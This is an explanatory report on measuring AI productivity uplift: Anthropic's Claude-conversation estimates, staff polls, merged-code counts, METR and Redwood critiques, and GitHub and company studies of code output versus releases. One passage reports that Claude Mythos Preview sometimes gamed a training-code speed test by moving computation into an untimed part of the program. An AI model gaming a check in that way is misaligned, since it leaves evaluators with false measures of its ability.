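Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had already used a language model as judge on a larger scale in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which covered 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed for each task and how many minutes the user had spent. Unlike Deng, they therefore estimated both halves of the ratio. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time, a speed factor of 5.

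Researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. The estimates correlated at 0.46 with the actual times on a log scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. The test was hard because Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Chat tasks tend to be short, so this error probably inflates the estimated time savings.

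Claude's estimates also can't account for what happens after a conversation ends. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80%. If the user then spends 27 minutes checking and repairing the result, the saving is 50% and the speed factor falls from 5 to 2. Tamkin and McCrory treat this as a main limitation and note that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings.

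To get from tasks to the economy, they matched conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Claude estimated how much of a worker's week each task takes, and the authors weighted occupations by total wages. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as no gain. METR summarises the result in one line: Claude is in regular use for about 11% of wage-weighted tasks and makes them five times as fast, so output rises by

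0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

or around 17%. Spread over the ten years that Tamkin and McCrory allow for everyone to adopt AI, this is their headline figure of 1.8% a year. They present it as an exercise with current models, not as a forecast.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about small improvements. If an activity takes up 11% of costs and becomes 1% more efficient, total output rises by about 0.11%. A fivefold speed-up can be treated as a series of small improvements. If the activity still takes up 11% of working time at every step, the steps add up to 0.11 × ln 5. Assuming a constant share is equivalent to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between this work and everything else.

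Cunningham calculated how much depends on that assumption, for a fivefold speed-up on work that fills 10% of a person's time:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if 10% is the share before AI | Output gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each kind of work needs the other) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 (constant share) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited (freely interchangeable) | 400% | Cannot occur |

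The same speed-up and share of time can mean a gain of 9% or 40%, depending on the elasticity. Researchers could calculate the elasticity from the share of time before and after people had AI, but session logs cover only the period after.

### METR's objection

METR thinks 17% is probably too high an estimate of value uplift, although one might expect it to be a lower bound because O*NET describes jobs as they were before AI. Each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks, and the calculation applies the speed-up in the conversations to the whole group. But people may have shifted, within the group, to the tasks that AI speeds up most.

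"Prepare memos" is one such group. Suppose an office worker spent four hours a week on memos before AI: half an hour on memos that summarised documents, and three and a half hours on memos that required talking to colleagues. AI makes the summaries five times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The worker now spends two hours on each kind. The group still takes four hours a week, and every memo in the logs shows a factor of 5, so the calculation applies that factor to all four hours. But the old mix of memos would now take 3.6 hours, an uplift of 1.1x, and the new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 3x, so a factor of 5 is above both bounds.

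METR argues that if the shift is large enough, an arbitrarily high speed-up in the logs is compatible with an arbitrarily small gain in value. METR doesn't estimate the size of the shift. Doing so would require a record of what people did within each group before they had AI.

### Anthropic's revised estimates

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. The estimate from each sample was again 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

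They then multiplied each task's gain by its success rate. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API records, and the adjustment reduced the estimate to 1.2 points a year for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. It still leaves out the time a person loses on a failed attempt before doing the work some other way.

The revision also drops the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, meaning the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 after allowing for failure. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failure. Appel and colleagues don't choose between these values, and the logs don't contain the information needed to do so.

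METR's objection applies to the revised figures too, because the new elasticity describes shifts between O*NET tasks and every task within a group still gets the same speed-up. The speed-ups also come partly from non-work conversations, since Claude classed only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work and the rest as coursework or personal use.

The agreement on 1.8 points is weaker confirmation than it looks. Many tasks appear only a few times in the million conversations, so the authors had to set a minimum number of conversations for including a task. They chose 200 because that reproduced their earlier result. With a minimum of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

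Deng proposes testing the method directly in a randomized trial. A judge would score the transcripts from the tasks done with AI, and researchers would compare its estimated speed-up with the measured one. She would also like AI developers to analyse their own staff's transcripts and publish the speed-ups they find.

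## What AI developers report about their own staff

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published three figures about its own work. Its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, according to an automated count. In a poll, its researchers estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company also judged, from a calculation it has not published, that AI had made its overall progress less than twice as fast. All three can be true because each measures something different.

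### The staff survey of August 2025

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% twelve months earlier.

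These averages are rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had respondents choose from eight options: getting less done, no significant change, five bands of 20 percentage points (from 0–20% more to 80–100% more), and "more than 100%". The average therefore depends on the value Anthropic assigned to each band. The top band has no upper limit, so it includes both people whose output slightly more than doubled and people who became five times as productive. About 14% of respondents chose it, so every 100 points added to that group's assumed gain raises the overall average by about 14 points.

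Respondents gave both figures in the same survey, so the growth from 20% to 50% depends on how well they remembered the earlier one. Anthropic warns that staff, who had to give their names, may have praised Claude more than they would have anonymously, and that people with strong opinions were more likely to answer. Half the sample came from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom responded. The other half answered a post on Slack, the company's internal chat system.

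Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done by anyone. Examples were interactive dashboards, documentation, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of all their work, about 16% of everything they did was new in this sense. If that share refers to output, then when a person produces 150 units instead of 100, about 24 of the extra 50 are work that nobody would otherwise have done. All 24 count towards the 50% gain, even if some were worth little.

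Anthropic asked its staff how Claude affected the time they spent on each type of task. On average, they reported spending slightly less time on each type and producing considerably more. Some reported spending much more time, mostly because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code or make sense of code they hadn't written themselves. A few said they spent longer for a better reason, such as persisting with a task they would once have given up on. Anthropic could not tell from its data what staff did with the time they saved.

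Anthropic knew about METR's 2025 trial and argued that its staff might be less prone to the same error. The conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large code bases and unwritten knowledge, closely match those of the work Anthropic's staff said they kept for themselves. The staff may plausibly have learned when not to use Claude, but METR's developers also chose when to use AI and often misjudged it. The interviews show that Anthropic's staff had rules for choosing tasks, but only measured times could show whether the rules worked.

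Amy Deng wanted AI developers to use material like these transcripts, but Anthropic did not estimate how much time the sessions saved. It measured how complex and independent the work was. Between February and August 2025, average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21, and people sent fewer messages per session. Staff were handing over larger pieces of work. However, Anthropic drew the same kind of sample from each period, so the transcripts show changes in the mix of work but not its volume.

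### Polls for the system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's recent cards include polls of its staff. According to METR, fewer than 20 people took part in the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6, and 130 people answered a Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview.

| Poll | People | Reported gain | Statistic |
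|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, all Claude tools | 132 | 1.5x | Average of answers in bands |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.5x | Mean |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | About 4x | Median and geometric mean |

The figures in the last two rows compare working with the model to working without AI. The column is not a reliable trend, because the polls differ in more than the model. The highest option in the August 2025 poll was "more than 100%", so nobody could have answered 4x. For Opus 4.6, reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one person reported 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the result from 2.2x to 2.5x.

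Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported a geometric mean productivity gain "on the order of 4×" among staff. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product, so answers of 1×, 4× and 16× have a geometric mean of 4×, the same as their median, but an ordinary mean of 7×. Two months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a median of around 4× for a March poll of 130 people from its research teams. METR's description suggests that this is the same poll. If so, a few extreme answers did not produce the 4× figure, although the answers varied widely according to the system card.

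The typical answer of 4x can still be wrong. Anthropic describes the question as how much more people produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. Read literally, this means uplift on old tasks, the lowest of METR's three measures, so if 4x were correct, the value of people's work should have risen at least as much. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents think instead of the tasks they do now, which would make 4x an upper bound on the rise in value. METR's own respondents gave a median of 3x for speed but no more than 2x for value, which fits that guess.

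Anthropic expects the true gain to be "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

Redwood Research doubts the 4x figure under a strict definition: how many times faster every employee would have to work without AI tools, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be indifferent between that and keeping the tools. Redwood's imprecise guess is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It believes that Anthropic employees who have studied the question would give an answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is an outsider's judgement and doesn't refute the poll, but it shows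 how much the estimate depends on the definition. If Redwood believed the strict 4x, it would shorten its median forecast for automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years. It also complained that the card did not give the poll question or say how long people spent on it.

### Counts of merged code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code that never reach the company's main code base. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative, partly because its system doesn't recognise all of Claude's code and the remaining lines include some that other programs generated.

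The typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers with agents are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, so much of that 20% is probably unrecognised AI output or automatically generated code.

The share of code that Claude writes can't be converted into a speed-up. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, engineers would be five times as fast only if writing code had taken up all their time and Claude's lines were the ones they would have written themselves. Engineers also spend time directing Claude and reading and checking its code.

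The eightfold rise has problems of its own, and Anthropic itself considers it an overstatement. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who published a note on this figure, lists several ways in which it could mislead:

- AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the middle estimate, 1.83x, its output of equivalent code has risen 4.4 times instead of 8.
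- Engineers may write more code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have built a web tool to display the dependencies between tasks in a project, and have redone a project's whole statistical method for one check.
- Writing code with agents is fun, so people may spend more time on it than its value justifies.
- Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. New kinds of contributors, or the loss of occasional ones, would change the average without changing what any engineer does.

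Kwa thinks the last problem is probably small and that longer code explains only part of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the last quarter of 2025, and he has heard that the newest models are not much wordier than their predecessors, so the growth since then must come mostly from something else. He infers from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

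Counts also include work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on the fixes, so they were worth less than four years of a person's work. How much less depends on how much harm the errors were doing, which Anthropic does not say.

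### Ratings by Claude and a test of training code

Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from Claude itself, which reads transcripts of staff sessions and judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This method can cover thousands of sessions, and if the judge stays the same, its errors may largely cancel out in a comparison over time. But transcripts don't include mistakes discovered after the session, and Deng found that a different judge tended to assume success when people left without complaint. If staff have come to trust Claude more and check less, the measured success rate will rise even if the quality of the work doesn't.

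Anthropic also tested whether Claude chooses next steps better than researchers do. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a detour, and asked several Claude models to suggest a next step after seeing only the work before that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

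Anthropic's test compared models with researchers at moments chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, when any sensible alternative has a good chance of winning. Anthropic therefore also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when researchers go wrong and 20% when they choose well, it beats them overall only if they go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving than that they have caught up with people.

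Anthropic also runs a test without human participants for every new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Opus 4 sped the code up about 3x in May 2025. Opus 4.5 later reached 17x, Opus 4.6 reached 34x, and Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

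These factors describe how fast the code runs, so they can't be compared with a fourfold gain for a researcher. They also depend on how much room the starting code left for improvement, and Anthropic advises against treating them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing models with each other is more useful because every model started from the same code, but it still requires checking for cheating. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had sometimes moved the computation to a part of the program that wasn't timed, and excluded the attempts in which it had cheated.

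Earlier system cards used tests like this one to check whether a model could do tasks that take a good researcher a few hours. If it failed, Anthropic could be fairly confident that the model wasn't about to transform its research. Mythos Preview passes the thresholds for top human performance on nearly all of the tasks, so the tests no longer provide that reassurance. Anthropic has had to rely more on judgement to decide whether AI is speeding up its progress to a dangerous degree.

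### Fourfold per person, less than twofold overall

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, a model crosses the relevant threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by compressing roughly two years of progress into one. Only acceleration from AI counts, so a lab that doubled its pace by hiring people or buying chips would not meet the second condition.

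To measure how fast its models are improving, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models before a certain release and another to the scores after it. The acceleration, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one, was between 1.86x and 4.3x, depending on which of three releases Anthropic used as the dividing point. Few of the benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so these figures are very uncertain, but at face value they mean the pace may already have doubled.

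Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled it. The people who made the main advances told interviewers that they had done so without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are secret. It gave outside reviewers more information. Like the polls, these interviews ask people to recall how much AI helped them, but people can probably judge who had an idea more easily than how much time a tool saved.

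Anthropic adds that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview came from its less capable predecessors, so it is not evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Redwood Research thinks this argument is backwards, because if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger model would be expected to produce a larger one.

In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic staff said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that nobody had noticed.

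A lab's progress depends on computing power as well as how fast its researchers work, because the lab has to test their ideas on computers, and promising ideas need large tests. If everyone works four times as fast but the lab has the same chips, they have to share those chips among many more ideas. The harder it is to replace experiments with thought, the less the lab gains from faster researchers.

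In a rough estimate, Redwood Research assumes that the pace of improvement in algorithms grows with researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55 and with computing power for experiments raised to the power of 0.45. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms then improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). But Redwood estimates that better algorithms account for only two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. Faster researchers don't speed up that remaining third, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

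Redwood considers powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and the answer changes a lot:

| Power on researchers' speed | Overall progress if researchers are 4x as fast | Researcher speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

A fourfold gain per person may therefore less than double the company's pace, but this is not certain. In the last row of the table, a fourfold gain is already enough for a doubling. Anthropic estimates that a doubling would need an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observes, or about 40x, which is beyond the other end of the table. In Redwood's formula, that corresponds to a power of roughly 0.25, so a true fourfold gain would have sped up the company by only about 1.3x.

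Redwood is "very skeptical" of the 40x figure if it refers to real speed. It suggests that Anthropic may be using an unpublished model that differs from the public ones, in which case Anthropic should publish it or let outsiders review it. Alternatively, Anthropic may mean that progress will double when staff report a 40x speedup in polls. That would be much less surprising, because if staff overstate their speedup, a higher reported figure corresponds to the same real effect.

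The two figures also have different baselines. The poll compares Mythos Preview with no AI, whereas the slopes compare recent progress with progress in a period when staff already had AI tools. If staff were 2.5 times as productive with Opus 4.6 as with no AI, and four times as productive with Mythos Preview, the new model made them only 1.6 times as productive as they had been with Opus 4.6.

Later cards reached the same conclusion. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's AI research abilities were on the expected trendline and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. In September, it still assessed the risk from automated research as low for Mythos 5.1, which it considered well below its human researchers and engineers in ability. METR's October finding of about two years of progress in one year is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of these cards. If the 80%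 that METR credited to AI means 80% of the extra year, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. That is just short of a doubling, and METR's uncertainty is easily large enough that the true factor could be above or below two.

### Incentives and outside checks

Anthropic has reasons to prefer high figures. It sells Claude Code, and high figures strengthen the argument of *When AI builds itself* that AI may come to build its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, Anthropic's announcement of a Claude Code feature to customers, reports that the company's engineers each merged 67% more pull requests a day as they adopted the tool. The staff survey cites the same 67% as rough support for the 50% gain that staff reported. But the pull request count has no comparison group, so it can't separate Claude's effect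 from other changes at a fast-growing company.

The risk assessments create the opposite incentive, because Anthropic's policy would require more comprehensive risk reports if the company became less confident that its models fall short of automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how this incentive might affect a poll. It examines the poll of 16 employees that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher.

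Participants read at the top of the poll that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, which covers both 1% and 45%. Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

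METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Follow-up can correct honest misunderstandings, and some of the five had been thinking of an easier threshold. But if a company questions only the answers that suggest danger, it will correct only the errors that overstate danger. The productivity poll for Mythos Preview had no such follow-up, so the two types of poll may well be biased in opposite directions.

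For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw an even chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for the previous model. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy and had talked to staff and observed their work. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement.

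METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication, although it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive information.

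Outsiders can test a model more easily than they can measure how much it speeds up a company's staff. One external tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Outsiders can't run a similar test of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, because only the company can survey them, read their transcripts or take their tools away.

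Redwood Research would like a third party to interview employees, managers and leaders at AI companies. METR proposes repeating its own survey at these companies, with the same questions at each. If staff at several companies then gave very different answers, the cause would more likely be differences in their models or their work than the wording of the questions.

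## Company and GitHub records: more code, fewer extra releases

Only Anthropic can count the code its engineers merge, but GitHub publishes the activity of every public project, and some other companies have opened their internal records to researchers. Three research groups used such records in 2026. Two found that the amount of code increased much more than the amount of finished software. The third studied a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output.

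### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

In these studies, developers or their employers decided who used AI, so the researchers needed another way to estimate what output would have been without it. They usually compared the change in output among people who adopted AI with the change over the same period among similar people who did not. Comparing adopters only with their own past is not enough, because output also changes with holidays, deadlines and new projects. For example, if adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while the others go from 10 to 12, adopters' output grows by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.2. The estimated gain from AI is the ratio of the two, 1.25, or 25%.

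Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without AI, adopters would have followed the same path as the comparison group. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to. For example, a developer may sign up for a coding agent because they are about to start a big project, and would have written more code that month anyway. Comparing developers with their own past removes permanent differences between them, such as speed, but not the effect of other changes that begin at the same time as adoption.

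### What happened at each stage

Demirer, Musolff and Yang used this approach on more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, "sync" agents work while the developer supervises, and "async" agents work on a task unsupervised and return a pull request. They identified Copilot adopters from Microsoft's records and users of the other tools from traces in public projects, such as the distinctively named configuration file that Claude Code reads.

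People often adopt a tool during a busy spell, so the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had opened a pull request on the matching day. They used that developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. They compared each person's weekly output with that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Their preferred figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting is over.

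| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% | No separate figure | +30% |

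The paper reports two pairs of figures that are easy to confuse. Sync agents alone led to 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. All generations of AI tools combined led to 180% more commits and 30% more releases, the figures quoted in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Both pairs appear in the version of 27 May 2026, so neither corrects the other. The first pair makes the gap between code and releases look larger because it uses lines of code, which agents tend to inflate. The gap for sync agents is still large when measured in commits, which rose by 109% while releases rose by 20%.

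The last column adds autocomplete figures from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 to agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the sums don't describe any one group of developers. The release figures also come from a much smaller group than the others, because the method divides by each person's earlier average and has to leave out anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Of the roughly 17,300 Claude Code adopters in the commit estimate, only 2,800 are in the release estimate. The release estimate therefore misses people who shipped their first program thanks to AI, and the true rise in releases could be higher than 20%.

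The commit figures overstate the rise in total output because they average each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises 11%, from 101 to 112. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Weighting each quarter by its earlier commits gives a rise of about 70%, compared with the headline 109%.

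The estimated increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of Codex and Copilot's sync agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was a better tool or attracted people who could make better use of it.

The study repeated its analysis on two products without AI to estimate how much adopting any tool in a busy spell might distort the results. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting gain. Those who started using Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, made about 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may have helped them, so 23% is a cautious upper limit for the distortion, far below 109%.

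As a further check, Demirer and colleagues point out that their autocomplete estimate agrees with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials of Copilot. But that estimate is for commits, and the trials counted pull requests, for which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates a gain of 11%. Both estimates lie within the trials' interval of 6% to 46%, which is so wide that agreement is weak confirmation.

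Demirer and Musolff are also paid research consultants for Microsoft, according to their NBER disclosure. Microsoft sells Copilot and supplied some of the data, though the small effect on releases is not a result a seller of coding tools would hope for.

### More apps, but no more use of them

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. New apps in Apple's App Store numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

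The researchers could measure use at every store except SourceForge, through ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new apps with almost no audience grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and on Chrome's, the share of extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

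The data fit two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, perhaps because AI helps people publish apps that nobody would have finished before. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention in search results and recommendations. The comparison is weaker than the one between developers because it only follows totals over time. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could have improved a great deal without appearing in any store.

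### One bottleneck calculation

Some of this loss follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put the law forward in 1967 in an argument about computers with many processors. Its formula is the lower of Cunningham's two bounds, 1/((1−*s*) + *s*/*β*), where AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *β*.

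Writing and testing code takes about 25% to 35% of the time spent on software, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain cited in the blog post *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*. At 30%, a 100-hour project includes 30 hours of coding and testing. If AI doubles the speed of that work, the project takes 85 hours, making it 1.18 times as fast. If coding and testing took no time, the project would still take 70 hours, making it 1.43 times as fast. Even if every line in Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code were useful, the same limit would apply at a company where the other 70 hours stayed the same.

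The formula assumes that the other work does not grow. Suppose review takes 10 of the remaining 70 hours, but AI leads people to write more code, so review takes 15 hours instead of 10. The project then takes 15 + 60 + 15 = 90 hours, and the factor falls from 1.18 to 1.11. If review grew by 15 hours instead of 5, the whole gain would disappear.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues allow for some replacement of human work, which Amdahl's law rules out, and estimate how much. In their model, each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Files need lines of code and someone to arrange them, and pull requests need commits and someone to check them. If the elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort were 0, they would be needed in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough extra code could raise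 output without limit.

They estimated 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. Suppose output at one stage rises by a factor *G* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With their values, the next stage's output rises by

(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The 0.75 means that, at the starting point, 1% more input from the previous stage yields 0.75% more output. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives 54% more files (51% measured). Using each result as the input to the next stage gives 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). The fit is good except for pull requests.

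The formula also implies that even unlimited growth in code would raise the number of files by only 59% and releases by only about 9%, hardly more than autocomplete already achieved. In such a model, writing still more code adds almost nothing, and only help at the later stages can raise output much further.

Sync agents raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4. Under the formula, that would mean 9% more releases, but releases rose by 20%. Commits and pull requests also rose well beyond the prediction. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents directly help with the later stages, by summarising changes or helping to prepare a pull request, and that the bottleneck moves towards the end of the process as tools improve.

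The elasticity is a rough estimate. It comes from fitting two numbers to five measurements, all of a 2022 autocomplete tool, and assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call their production function "highly stylized" and warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. The model also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. If developers used the time they saved on coding to review and release more, part of the measured gain came from that extra effort, and the true elasticity could be even lower. It isn't clear that they did. Chen and Stratton say in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* that AI assistance may not reduce engineers' coding work.

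### Review inside companies

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which covers 718 firms, found that coding sped up but colleagues then took longer to check the code. An earlier version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineering teams, that version found no significant increase in features shipped and no visible shift towards more valuable work. The lack of a statistically significant increase doesn't rule out a modest gain, especially since finished features vary much more in size than pull requests do.

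Jellyfish suggests several causes for the missing features besides slow review. Teams may spend the saved time on more testing or on fixing old problems, which improves the software without adding features. Many companies also use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance rather than work that customers would notice. If so, the missing features are partly a result of managers' choices and could appear when those choices change.

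The most detailed evidence on code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

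That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, 113 of whom never adopted an AI tool. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the second could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate AI's effect, because nearly everyone's use grew steeply in the same months and the methods attribute the effect of that growth to the month rather than to AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could also overstate AI's effect, because developers who never adopted it still helped review their colleagues' extra code, which may have left them less time to write their own.

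Developers can meet a target without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into several pull requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains began when each developer started using AI, not when the order went out. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the total gain. These findings are evidence against gaming, but they don't show that the additional code was valuable.

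The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by giving review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
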